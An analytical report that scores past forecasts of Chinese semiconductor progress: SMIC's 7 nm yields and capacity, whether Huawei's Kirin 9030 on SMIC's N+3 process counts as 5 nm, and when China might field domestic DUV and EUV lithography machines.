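At Huawei's first chip technology briefing in six years, on 13 October 2026, Xu Songyu, who manages its phone chips, said that the company had shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin processors since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. The total includes devices other than phones. The Chinese report of the briefing by Phoenix (凤凰网), *麒麟归来三年，华为终端发货破亿* (2026), uses a term that covers consumer devices in general, and lists Huawei's Mate, Pura, nova and Enjoy lines among them. The total is Huawei's own figure, and the company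 did not break it down by process, so it may include cheaper devices with older chips.

Even so, it is hard to reconcile with very low yields. The briefing came about 37 months after the end of August 2023. At 550 processors to a wafer and a 50% yield, 100 million processors would take about 364,000 wafers, or just under 10,000 a month. At a 15% yield, they would take 1.2 million wafers, or more than 32,000 a month, nearly three times what SMIC was devoting to 7 nm in late 2023. If only 60 million of the products had 7 nm-class chips, a 15% yield would still require more than 19,000 wafers a month for Huawei's consumer devices alone.

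Huawei's position in the phone market supports the same conclusion. Xinhua's *Huawei unveils high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026) cites figures from the research firm IDC showing that Huawei led China's phone market in the second quarter of 2026, with 22.6% of shipments. Schleich and Reinsch's suggestion that the new chip might reach only a small fraction of Huawei's phones looks wrong. But Huawei still sells fewer phones than it used to. It sold 240 million in 2019 alone, more than twice the number of Kirin products it shipped in the three years after the Mate 60 Pro.

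### SMIC's 7 nm capacity

SMIC does not report 7 nm capacity separately, and its published totals are a poor guide to it. Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) that SMIC's plants ran at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter of 2026. Total capacity was 1.117 million wafers a month, measured in 200 mm wafers, and a 300 mm wafer counts as 2.25 of these. Even 50,000 advanced 300 mm wafers a month would therefore be only a tenth of the total, so the plants could be nearly full whether the 7 nm lines were doing well or badly.

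Outside estimates differ by more than a factor of two. SemiAnalysis gave what it called a conservative figure of 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In February 2026, Nikkei's sources estimated that the whole country was making fewer than 20,000 relatively advanced wafers a month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026).

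Part of the gap may arise because SemiAnalysis estimates capacity, while Nikkei's sources described output, which is lower if machines lack parts or still need tuning. That seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, because demand for the wafers is intense. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes the shortage of this capacity as a more immediate problem for Chinese AI chips than design skill. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, may provide some relief. According to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, it can now make 7 nm-class chips too, but only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

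Because of this disagreement, the most bullish forecast from 2023 can't be scored. If Patel and colleagues' forecast of 30,000 wafers a month was for early 2025, SemiAnalysis's later figures suggest that SMIC reached that level roughly on time, while Nikkei's suggest that it still hadn't a year later. SemiAnalysis is also assessing its own forecast with its own model of SMIC's plants.

CSIS's sources had similarly forecast 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024, but for 14 nm and 7 nm combined. Wccftech reported in *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* that sources later told CSIS SMIC was aiming for 50,000 a month at 7 nm alone by the end of 2025. SMIC missed that target by a wide margin, according to Nikkei's numbers.

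SMIC's 7 nm output counts as volume production by any ordinary standard. Even the lower estimate would allow tens of millions of phone chips a year at a 50% yield. SMIC is still far from matching TSMC, which raised its own 7 nm output to more than 100,000 wafers a month.

### Where the yield figures came from

None of the yield figures in circulation in 2023 came from SMIC, and most had no named source.

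| Yield for the Kirin 9000S | Who gave it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Unnamed commentators, whom Patel and colleagues dismiss | None given |
| As low as 15% | Schleich and Reinsch for CSIS | General difficulty of 7 nm without EUV |
| Below 50% | Research firms that Hogan does not name | None given |
| About 50% | Industry sources, speaking to CSIS | Not stated |
| Above 50% | TechInsights, as Hogan reports | Good condition of the chips it examined |
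| About 83%, from a defect density of 0.14 per cm² | Sources in China, speaking to Patel and colleagues | Hearsay |

The 83% yield is calculated from a defect density of 0.14 per cm² with the standard yield formula. If 550 processors fit on a wafer, each can take up at most 1.3 cm², and e^(−1.3 × 0.14) is about 0.83. A 50% yield would imply a defect density above 0.5 per cm².

These two estimates may be compatible. The formula counts only the dies lost to defects. Other dies work but run too slowly or use too much power to sell, and Patel and colleagues admitted they did not know how many SMIC lost this way. If 40% of the working dies were unsellable for these reasons, an 83% yield would fall to about 50%.

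Patel and colleagues also pointed to TechInsights' images, which showed clean, regular transistors and wiring that they would not expect from a failing process. They cited reports on Chinese forums that different Mate 60 Pros performed much alike. A chipmaker short of good dies tends to relax its standards, so its chips vary more. Phones with chips made on Samsung's 4LPX process, for example, had differed by more than 10%. This evidence is suggestive, but forum posts are much less reliable than a controlled test of many phones.

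CSIS's sources later gave a lower yield, 20%, for Huawei's AI chips. The dies in those chips are so much larger that the figure is a poor guide to phone chip yields. People who quote it as SMIC's "7 nm yield" make the phone business look much worse than it probably is.

Judging by the shipments and the sources, the phone chip's yield in late 2023 was most plausibly about half or better. That would be well short of the 76% that TSMC reached in 2017 without EUV, so Kendler was right that SMIC's yields were poor by industry standards. But it was wrong to conclude that poor yields would keep the volume small. CSIS calculated that, at the price Apple had paid TSMC, the entire output of a 7 nm plant making 35,000 wafers a month would cost $4.2 billion a year. The Chinese government had already put more than $100 billion into its chip industry.

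### Who was surprised

Anyone who had followed SMIC's announcements had little reason to be surprised that it could make 7 nm chips. TSMC had made them without EUV by 2018, Liang had said in 2020 that SMIC would do the same, and TechInsights had reported on a SMIC 7 nm chip a year before the Mate 60 Pro came out. The surprise was greatest in Washington, where the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, asked for more information about the phone's chip and Republican members of the House suspected a breach of the export rules.

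One reason was the mistaken belief that 7 nm requires EUV, which TechInsights traces to the publicity around the EUV ban. The industry's move to EUV soon afterwards made the belief plausible, but TSMC's annual report for 2020 explains that EUV replaced some immersion steps in its 6 nm process "for better yield and shorter cycle time".

Secrecy also played a part. SMIC stopped using the term 7 nm after 2020, and Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro without a launch event. Officials who relied on company statements would have learned little after Liang's letter. But the Commerce Department's own licensing files recorded billions of dollars of equipment going to SMIC.

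Specialists were also surprised, but by the chip's quality. Patel and colleagues called the A510 result their most shocking finding, and noted that Huawei had also found Chinese suppliers for radio components that many had thought China could not make.

Those who doubted that SMIC could produce at scale had less excuse than it may seem, because TSMC's experience was relevant to scale too. According to Patel and colleagues, TSMC reached its 100,000 wafers a month, at very high yield, using ASML's original NXT:1980i, and SMIC could still buy later versions of that machine in 2023. SMIC had less experience than TSMC and worse access to American parts and engineers, which were good reasons to expect a slower and more expensive expansion, but not to expect almost none.

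## 5 nm: what was expected and whether it has been reached

TSMC started making 5 nm chips in 2020, and Huawei was among its first customers until American rules cut it off that September. After the Mate 60 Pro came out, forecasters turned to predicting when SMIC could make such chips for Huawei instead. Chips made with SMIC's next process, N+3, went on sale in late 2025 in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. Some people call N+3 a 5 nm-class process and others call it an improved 7 nm process, so most of the forecasts are right or wrong depending on which description one accepts.

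### What forecasters predicted

Burn Lin, a former TSMC vice-president who was the first to propose immersion lithography, told Bloomberg in October 2023 that SMIC should be able to reach 5 nm with the ASML machines it already had, according to the South China Morning Post's *Huawei, SMIC chip advances cannot be stopped by 'futile' US sanctions*. He gave no date. Asia Times reports that he also said in the interview that the quadruple patterning this requires would be slow and costly. He did not suggest that the resulting chips would be competitive.

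A month earlier, Patel and colleagues had expected "a true 5nm based chip in 2025 or 2026" if the restrictions stayed as they were, with large AI chips not long after. They defined 5 nm as a process with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre, and they expected SMIC to call it N+3.

They also thought making 5 nm chips without EUV would be affordable. They estimated that it would raise the cost of lithography by 55–60%. Lithography is only about 30% of the cost of processing a 5 nm wafer, so the whole wafer would cost about 17–18% more, which they rounded up to 20%. They acknowledged that this leaves out yield, which can easily matter more than everything else in the calculation. If half as many chips on a wafer work, each working chip costs twice as much.

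Improve the News Foundation's *Will China Produce Any Volume of Functional 5nm Chips by 2026?* collects several shorter predictions. In April 2023, before the Mate 60 Pro was released, Phelix Lee called Chinese 5 nm chips "quite unlikely, at least in the next five years". Robert Maire expected them in about two years if SMIC kept up its pace, which the foundation takes to mean 2025.

The boldest claim came from unnamed people familiar with SMIC's plans. In February 2024 the Financial Times, in *China on cusp of next-generation chip production despite US curbs*, reported that SMIC had put together new production lines in Shanghai and aimed to mass-produce 5 nm phone processors for Huawei "as early as this year", using American and Dutch machines it already had. If the phone chips went well, SMIC would then make Huawei's Ascend 920 AI processor on the same process.

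The newspaper's sources also said that SMIC charged 40–50% more than TSMC for 5 nm and 7 nm products, and that its yield was less than a third of TSMC's. If the premium applied to whole wafers, Huawei would be paying more than four times as much for each working chip. That is far more than the 20% in Patel and colleagues' estimate, but it is consistent with what the engineers told Asia Times, that 5 nm without EUV could cost several times as much. Douglas Fuller, an expert on China's chip industry, wondered whether the plan was just a demonstration for the Chinese government, but said it might happen "if money is no object". Telecoms.com's *Huawei reportedly set to produce 5nm smartphone chips* (2024) suggested that the sources may have had an interest in how capable Chinese chipmaking looked.

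Zhang Ping'an, who runs Huawei's cloud business, sounded less confident. At a conference in mid-2024 he said, "We will not get 3nm, and we will not get 5nm." According to Huawei Central, he added that solving 7 nm would be very good. TrendForce's *Huawei Executive Acknowledges Production Bottleneck* (2024) traces the remarks to the Chinese outlet Phoenix and interprets them to mean that China was unlikely to achieve either process.

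Zhang's remarks can also be read as describing what Huawei could buy, with no forecast about SMIC. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei exec concerned over China's inability to obtain 3.5nm chips* reports that he contrasted TSMC's growing supply with China's inability to buy the chips under sanctions. ("3.5 nm" probably runs 3 nm and 5 nm together, and the date given for the speech, 9 June, can't be right if TrendForce was reporting on it on 3 June.) Zhang then argued for getting more out of 7 nm through better system design, which fits either reading.

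Gao and Wu (2024), in *China's chip advances stall as U.S. curbs hit Huawei AI Product*, cited people who expected Huawei's main chips to stay at 7 nm until at least 2026. Their Bloomberg report appeared in November 2024, a week before Huawei unveiled the Mate 70. Its processor turned out to use N+2, so SMIC had missed the date given in the Financial Times. One likely reason, which Gao and Wu described, is that engineers on at least one trial line had to replace Chinese machines with foreign ones to get a reasonable output. They also quoted Ying-Wu Liu, an analyst at the research firm Yole, who doubted that China could make 5 nm chips "with profitable yields and sufficient volume", which is much harder than putting one on sale.

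In December 2024 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told the Dutch newspaper NRC that the EUV ban would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West. He was talking about chipmaking in general, and Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind in chipmaking* and TrendForce's *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet* (2024) mention no node. People often list his statement as a 5 nm forecast, however, and Improve the News Foundation inserts "in producing 5nm" into the quotation in brackets.

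In January 2023, GPP Review, a policy journal at Georgetown University, published a table with longer-range forecasts. It rates China against the state of the art in each part of the industry at the time of writing, five years later and ten years later. Its "leading-edge logic" row covers everything below 7 nm. The five-year forecast can't be checked until January 2028. Even then, a Chinese 5 nm chip wouldn't be enough to show whether it was right, because the state of the art will have moved on.

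### Two laptops mistaken for a breakthrough

In December 2023, three months after the Mate 60 Pro came out, Huawei released a laptop, the Qingyun L540, and listed its Kirin 9006C processor as a 5 nm chip. This looked like another major advance by SMIC, and Tom's Hardware's *China poised to break 5nm barrier* presumed that SMIC had made the chip.

TechInsights took the laptop apart for Bloomberg, which published the result on 5 January 2024 (Bloomberg Law, *Huawei Teardown Shows 5nm Chip Made in Taiwan, Not China*, 2024). The chip was 5 nm, but TSMC had made it. According to TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop*, the chip's process and wiring layers matched those of the Kirin 9000, the phone chip that TSMC built for Huawei in 2020. The chip was packaged in the last week of August 2020, about two weeks before TSMC's deliveries to Huawei stopped, so Huawei had kept it in stock for more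 than three years.

In May 2025, Huawei launched the MateBook Fold with a new processor, the Kirin X90. Huawei didn't name the process, but Chinese reports called it SMIC's first 5 nm chip. On 2 June, Hutcheson (2025) wrote in *The Chip Insider*, a TechInsights newsletter, that Huawei appeared to have reached 5 nm a quarter earlier than he had predicted in 2023, though he questioned how closely it matched Western 5 nm. Three weeks later, TechInsights's *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) reported that the chip was made with N+2, the same 7 nm process as the chip in the Mate 60 Pro. TechInsights concluded that SMIC probably couldn't yet make a 5 nm equivalent at scale.

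If the second quarter of 2025 was a quarter early, as Hutcheson's remark implies, his 2023 forecast was for 5 nm in about the third quarter.

### What the Kirin 9030 teardowns found

The real successor to N+2 arrived in the Mate 80 series. On 11 December, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reported that the series' Kirin 9030 processor used N+3, and described N+3 as a scaled-down version of SMIC's 7 nm-class process. It found N+3 "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. TechInsights had called N+3 "SMIC's 5nm" in June 2025, before it had a chip to measure.

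TechInsights sells its detailed measurements to subscribers. SemiAnalysis published its own measurements in June 2026 in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). Ahmad also worked on the 2023 forecast of a "true" 5 nm chip. For comparison, SemiAnalysis opened a cheap phone processor that TSMC makes on N6, its refined 7 nm process.

Designers build a chip's logic from small standard cells in rows of fixed height, so density depends mostly on cell height and the spacing between transistor gates. Ahmad and Wagner calculate density from these dimensions using a weighted average of two common cells, a simple logic gate (60%) and a one-bit storage cell called a flip-flop (40%). The table gives their measurements for N+3 and N6. The N+2 dimensions follow from the percentage changes they report, and the last column is their estimate of a possible next process.

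| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 | "N+4" (theoretical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm | 198 nm |
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm | 54 nm |
| Pitch of the lowest wiring layer | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm | not given |
| Million transistors per mm² | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 | 137.8 |

They reckon that the theoretical N+4 would be level with N5, TSMC's first 5 nm process. Its density follows from the smaller cell:

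113.4 × (228 × 57) ÷ (198 × 54) ≈ 137.8.

Reversing the same calculation gives about 93 for N+2, if nothing else about the cells changed. Patel and colleagues had judged N+2 about as dense as TSMC's original 7 nm process, N7. N+3's density is therefore a little less than halfway between that of N+2, SMIC's first good 7 nm process, and that of TSMC's 5 nm process. Before N+3 came out, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen had called SMIC's next process "5.5nm", which slightly overstates its density.

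The 32.5 nm wiring pitch made headlines because it is tighter than the 36 nm in chips that Intel sells on 18A, its newest process. Ahmad and Wagner call their own headline figure cherry-picked. It describes the lowest layer, which only connects transistors inside a cell. Signals between cells travel on higher layers, and the most important of these has a 40 nm pitch, the same as on N6. SMIC appears to have used quadruple patterning to print the lowest layer without EUV, whereas double patterning would be enough for N6.

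N+3 also seems to perform more like a 7 nm process than a 5 nm one. Apple's M1, a 2020 laptop processor made on TSMC's 5 nm process, has a main core 57% faster than the Kirin 9030's at similar power. The M1's core does 35% more work per clock cycle, which reflects its design, and its clock is 16% faster, which depends more on the process. Design and process aren't fully separate, though, because a denser process gives designers more transistors to use.

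### Why the label is disputed

The main argument for calling N+3 a 5 nm process is that people used the terms that way beforehand. Patel and colleagues used "N+3" and "5nm" for the same future process in 2023, and TechInsights was still doing so in mid-2025. A forecaster who said in those years that SMIC would soon make 5 nm chips very likely meant whatever process came after N+2.

Some in the industry want to judge chips by computing performance instead of physical dimensions. According to ChinaTechNews's *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance as Chinese Tech Sector Adapts* (2026), Xie Zhifeng, a co-founder of SMIC, takes this view and puts China's logic chips at "7-nanometer and 5-nanometer levels". This standard is too loose to score forecasts by, because a designer with enough silicon and electricity can match a 5 nm chip's performance on a much older process.

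TechInsights and SemiAnalysis have the better argument. A node label is useful only for comparing one company's process with another's, and N+3 is close to N6 and well short of N5. It also falls about 13% short of the threshold of 130 million that Patel and colleagues set.

Huawei's next phone chip will make the labels even harder to compare. *Huawei's new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says* (Deng, 2026) reported that it would use a new stacking method called LogicFolding. The method splits a circuit across dies bonded face to face, which shortens the wires. Huawei counts the transistors in all the layers against the area of one, so two layers of N+3 would count as about 227 million transistors per square millimetre. That is far above N5, though neither layer would be any finer than before. Ahmad and Wagner applied the same counting to a forthcoming AMD chip and got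 460 million per square millimetre for 2026, while Huawei's roadmap reaches 295 million only in 2031.

Huawei announced the Kirin 9050 Pro, presumably the stacked chip, in September 2026 and said it contained no American components, according to *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components* (Amir, 2026). That claim concerns the supply chain and doesn't indicate which node the chip was made on.

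### Yield and volume

SMIC doesn't disclose its yields at these nodes, and the most useful outside estimates for N+3 were made before the chip went on sale. *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* (LaPedus, June 2025) quoted TD Cowen analyst Krish Sankar, who believed that SMIC's "5.5nm" process was still on a pilot line with yields below 20%. Sankar put 7 nm yields at 60–70%, up from under 40% in late 2023. CSIS's sources gave a higher figure for late 2023, 50%. Consultant Sam Wang estimated yields of 36% for a phone processor and 15% for a large AI chip on a Chinese 5 nm-class process, but these figures come from a model and depend on its assumptions.

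Earlier guesses are even less reliable. According to Asia Times, the 30–40% figure that circulated in early 2024 came from a writer at the news site Wccftech, at a time when SMIC had no such product.

Teardowns don't reveal the yield, but they give reason for pessimism about it. Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights expects "significant yield challenges" because the wiring is very tight, as quoted in 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*.

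Even a 20% yield would be enough for an expensive phone. The Kirin 9030 measures about 140 mm², so a wafer holds roughly 500, of which 100 would work. Ten million phones a year would take about 8,300 wafers a month at that yield, or 3,300 at a 50% yield. A state-backed industry could afford 8,300, but that is more than 40% of the 20,000 advanced wafers a month that Nikkei's sources gave as the upper limit for the whole country in early 2026.

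By the formula in the first section, a 20% yield at 1.4 cm² implies a defect density of about 1.15 per cm². At that density, only about one in ten thousand large AI dies of 8 cm² would work without spare circuitry.

N+3 chips are certainly in products on sale. The process has probably reached volume production too, since Huawei uses it in its main flagship phones, but Huawei hasn't said how many it has shipped. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong on the government's orders, which would make little sense if N+3 barely worked.

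### The forecasts scored under both definitions

Under the loose definition, N+3 counts as 5 nm, and China reached the milestone, a product on sale, in late November 2025. The strict definition, from Patel and colleagues, requires more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre, counted on a single layer. N+3 doesn't meet it, and in June 2026 Ahmad and Wagner described a SMIC process that dense as still theoretical. The strict column therefore assumes that China hadn't reached 5 nm by early December 2026, though a teardown of the Kirin 9050 Pro could still show otherwise. Errors are in years and are positive if China reached the milestone earlier than forecast.

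| Forecast | Prediction | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phelix Lee, April 2023 | Unlikely before April 2028 | Wrong, +2.4 or more | No error yet |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2023 | 2025 or 2026, if the rules didn't change | Right | Weeks left, but the rules changed |
| Robert Maire, 2023 | About 2025 | Right | −1 and growing |
| Hutcheson, 2023 | About the third quarter of 2025 | −0.2 | −1.2 and growing |
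| Burn Lin, October 2023 | Possible with existing machines, no date | Right | Undecided |
| Financial Times sources, February 2024 | Mass production as early as 2024 | About −1 | About −2 and growing |
| Zhang Ping'an, mid-2024 | China will not get 5 nm | Wrong | Right so far |
| Gao and Wu's sources, November 2024 | Huawei at 7 nm until at least 2026 | Wrong by a month | Right |
| Christophe Fouquet, December 2024 | 10 to 15 years behind | +4 to +9 | No error yet |

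The dates in Fouquet's row, 2030 to 2035, come from counting his 10 to 15 years from TSMC's first 5 nm chips in 2020, an assumption he didn't make. If he meant how long China would trail in chipmaking as a whole, his forecast can't be tested against a single chip.

Most of the verdicts reverse under the strict definition. The people who expected 5 nm in about 2025 go from roughly right to at least a year too optimistic, and Zhang and Bloomberg's sources go from wrong to right. Only the Financial Times's sources were too early by about a year or more under both definitions, and their miss is partly a matter of wording, since they said "as early as" 2024.

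The forecasters didn't all mean the same thing by 5 nm, so no single column is fair to all of them. Patel and colleagues wrote "true 5nm" and put a number on it, so the strict column is the fair one for them. Their condition also failed five weeks after they wrote, when the US tightened its rules, and the Dutch followed in 2024, so they could fairly say that their forecast was never tested. The loose column is fairer for the Financial Times's sources, because they were describing a particular SMIC production line. They were about a year too early. Gao and Wu's sources were right, because they were talking about chips built around the existing 7 nm technology, which is a good description of N+3.

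## Forecasts of when China would build its own lithography machines

SMIC has printed all its 7 nm and N+3 chips on machines from ASML, and China is buying fewer of those machines. China's share of ASML's system sales had fallen to 14% by the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). Earlier stockpiling explains part of the drop. But the MATCH Act would ban servicing the immersion machines that SMIC, Huawei and three other Chinese companies already own, as well as selling these companies new ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

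Patel and colleagues' 2023 estimate for SMIC implies about 2,000 7 nm wafers a month for each advanced immersion machine. At that rate, China would need about 50 machines making nothing else to reach its reported target of 100,000 advanced wafers a month. It owns more than 50, but it also needs them for memory and older logic chips. Once China can't import more, it can increase its output of advanced chips only by taking machines from other work, using them better, or building its own. According to the AI Futures Project, building its own DUV machines would let China make more AI chips, while building EUV machines would let it make better ones.

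### Khan's forecast and the CSET survey

In the December 2019 paper that contained the 90 nm forecast, Khan also predicted that China "very likely will fail" to build a competitive lithography industry within ten years. Khan cited a shortage of skilled labour, the complexity of the machines and the advantages of established firms. The body of the paper is more tentative than this summary, describing the analysis as preliminary and listing research still to do, including a study of how Taiwan and Japan built their chip industries.

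The forecast runs to December 2029 and is holding up well after seven years. Its word "competitive" refers to the last of the four milestones, output that rivals the world leader's. ASML has kept nearly all of the market for immersion machines. In CSET's *China Lags in Chip Lithography, Influential DC Think Tank Says*, two of Khan's former colleagues, Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen, still call lithography "the critical chokepoint".

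In 2021 CSET asked seven semiconductor experts when China would develop an internationally competitive photolithography industry. The AI Futures Project reasonably considers this wording too vague. An expert might take "competitive" to mean that TSMC would buy the machines, or only that SMIC would choose them over ASML's, and neither is the same as being able to print 7 nm chips. A forecast of when one of these will happen can't be scored by when another does. Didier Scemama, an analyst at Bank of America, treated competitiveness separately in Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*. He thought a Chinese machine might take five, ten or fifteen years and was "highly unlikely" to compete with ASML's, but would be "good enough for China".

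The survey is more useful on what holds China back. The experts rated skilled people as the most important thing Chinese toolmakers lacked, about as important as investment, blueprints and machines to reverse-engineer combined, which matches Khan's view of tacit know-how. But CSET was less pessimistic than Khan had been. Its *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* describes catching up as hard but "not impossible" for a country with China's resources and political will.

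### The 28 nm machine that SMEE kept promising

Other forecasters thought a Chinese machine was nearly ready. CnTechPost (2020) reported in June that SMEE would deliver China's first 28 nm lithography machine in 2021 or 2022. Verdict narrowed this to the fourth quarter of 2021 and predicted that, without American equipment, China would make its own 28 nm chips by the end of that year and 20 nm chips by early 2023. That schedule left at most three months between the delivery of an untried machine and the first chips. By comparison, chipmakers were not using EUV in production until 2019, 13 years after ASML shipped its first EUV samples to customers.

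SMEE missed the date. In 2023, Tech Wire Asia's *China is anticipating its first 28nm lithography machine* gave a new date, the end of that year. Tom's Hardware's *China's First 28nm Lithography Tool to Be Delivered This Year* traced that date to an unnamed source in a Chinese newspaper. That December, a state-backed company with an indirect stake in SMEE announced the machine on WeChat. The company's shares rose 8%, and it then removed the mention, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese company claims chipmaking tool breakthrough*. Hutcheson's *SMEE* suggested that censors might have acted because the machine could make 28 nm chips. A simpler explanation is that the machine wasn't ready. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that no factory had ever deployed it, although SMEE had said earlier that year that customers were in the final stage of validating it.

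Verdict's forecast was about five years too early if judged by SMEE's own machine, and that gap is still growing. The gap is nearly four years if a 28 nm machine from any Chinese company counts, because SMIC was testing one from another firm, Yuliangsheng, by September 2025.

SMEE's sales record gave reason for doubt from the start. It began work in 2002, aiming to make DUV machines, and earned about $50 million from an early model before dropping it for lack of interest. It built a prototype 90 nm machine in 2011 but has sold almost none. An executive at another Chinese toolmaker told Nikkei Asia about seeing an SMEE machine that still didn't work properly after a year at a customer's plant. SMEE has done better with less demanding machines for packaging chips.

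According to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, one reason for the repeated promises is that local governments, universities and companies in China compete for recognition and funding from Beijing, and announcing a breakthrough helps them get it. That is also a good reason to discount SMEE's latest claims, reported in DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026), that more than 90% of the key components in its wafer-printing machines are Chinese and that the machines are moving into volume production. The claims cover these machines as a group, so they may not apply to the 28 nm model.

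### The Yuliangsheng machine

Yuliangsheng started only in 2022. Its parent company, SiCarrier, grew out of Huawei, and SMEE has lent it staff and technical help. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's 28 nm immersion machine, with mass production planned for 2027 at the earliest. The newspaper compared the machine with ASML's NXT:1950i, a model from about 2008.

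By July 2026 a state-owned company, Aishengna, had taken over lithography teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE and begun production, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported the next day that it had already delivered the first five. In September, sources told the Financial Times of a target of 12 Yuliangsheng machines by the end of the year, but they may have been counting different machines.

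Much of the coverage called this mass production, which stretches the term. ASML typically delivers about 130 immersion machines a year. JP Morgan analysts objected that "a handful" of machines is very different from machines fit for high-volume manufacturing, which must stay fast, accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers. SMIC and Huawei are still testing the new machines, which are meant for making AI processors, on simpler chips.

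No one has published the machine's speed or its overlay, which is how precisely it aligns one exposure with another. Overlay matters most for 7 nm chips because they need multipatterning. ASML's best immersion machines keep overlay error to 2.5 nm and process 330 wafers an hour. If the Chinese machines were as productive as Patel and colleagues assumed SMIC's ASML machines to be, five of them would add about 10,000 7 nm wafers a month and 20 would add about 40,000. The first batches of machines will almost certainly add much less.

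The machines also contain foreign parts. Sources told the Financial Times that Yuliangsheng used lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. According to TrendForce, the sources suggested that such lenses could come from the secondhand market. Many other critical parts come from Japan, and Tom's Hardware attributes the low output planned for 2026 to delays at component suppliers. A forecast that China will print chips on machines assembled in China could come true years before a forecast that it will do so without foreign parts, and China would remain exposed to export controls until it no longer needed those parts.

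### EUV rumours and the Shenzhen prototype

In March 2025, Chinese media reported that Huawei would start trial production with an EUV machine that year and mass production in 2026. No primary source confirmed this. In *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"*, Hutcheson (2025) asked at the time whether the excitement was about anything more than new ideas that relied on Western technology.

The rumours had some basis. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a government project in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, with Huawei coordinating the companies and institutes involved. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor and generated EUV light, but by December it had not made a working chip. So the forecast of trial production in 2025 was at least a year too early, and mass production will not happen in 2026.

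The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, according to two people who knew the project, but those close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. Both dates refer to a working sample, the first of the four milestones. By April 2026, The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) was describing the 2028 goal as the start of mass production, a far bolder forecast than any Reuters' sources had made. Reuters contrasted the 2030 date with analysts' belief that China would need a decade to match the West on chips, but producing a first working chip would not mean matching the West.

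The known gaps between China's technology and ASML's are large. One Chinese team's light source produces about 100 watts, compared with about 600 in ASML's production machines. Another team's source converts 3.42% of its laser energy into EUV light, while a commercial machine needs about 5.5%. Reuters' sources considered the optics an even bigger problem, because the project couldn't get mirrors like those Zeiss makes for ASML.

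In October 2026 a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, showed another prototype light source and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. The two forecasts are compatible, since a light source is only one part of an EUV machine.

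### A forecast from ASML's own history

The most explicit forecast of these milestones came in June 2026 from the AI Futures Project and The Substrate, an online publication. They forecast when Chinese DUV machines capable of 7 nm, and Chinese EUV machines capable of 5 nm, would enter large-scale commercial use. That is a clearer target than the one in CSET's survey, or in the lithography questions from RAND and Metaculus. Their method is a base rate, a forecast that starts from how long the same task took before:

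forecast year = China's start year + years the pioneers took.

The comparison has an industry-level version, which counts from the start of each side's development work, and a product-level version, which counts the years from the ASML machine most similar to China's current one.

| Target and method | What the pioneers did | Years | China's start | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, industry, early | Nikon's first DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 30 | SMEE begins (2002) | 2032 |
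| DUV, industry, late | ASML's first commercial DUV machine (1991) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 27 | SMEE's first machine of that type (2011) | 2038 |
| DUV, product, early | ASML's 2007 machines to its 7 nm-capable NXT:1980Di (2015) | 8 | Yuliangsheng's prototype (2025) | 2033 |
| DUV, product, late | ASML's 2007 machines to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 11 | Yuliangsheng's prototype (2025) | 2036 |
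| EUV, industry, early | An EUV research consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 23 | "Made in China 2025" plan (2015) | 2038 |
| EUV, industry, late | The same | 23 | Huawei and others begin serious work (2021) | 2044 |
| EUV, product, early | ASML's 2008 demonstration machine to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 12 | Shenzhen prototype (2025) | 2037 |
| EUV, product, late | ASML's 2006 demonstration machine to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 14 | Shenzhen prototype (2025) | 2039 |

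The DUV forecasts centre on about 2035, and the EUV forecasts on 2038 or 2041, depending on the method. The AI Futures Project presents these as starting points for forecasters to adjust, and argues that predicting either milestone for the 2020s requires a strong justification.

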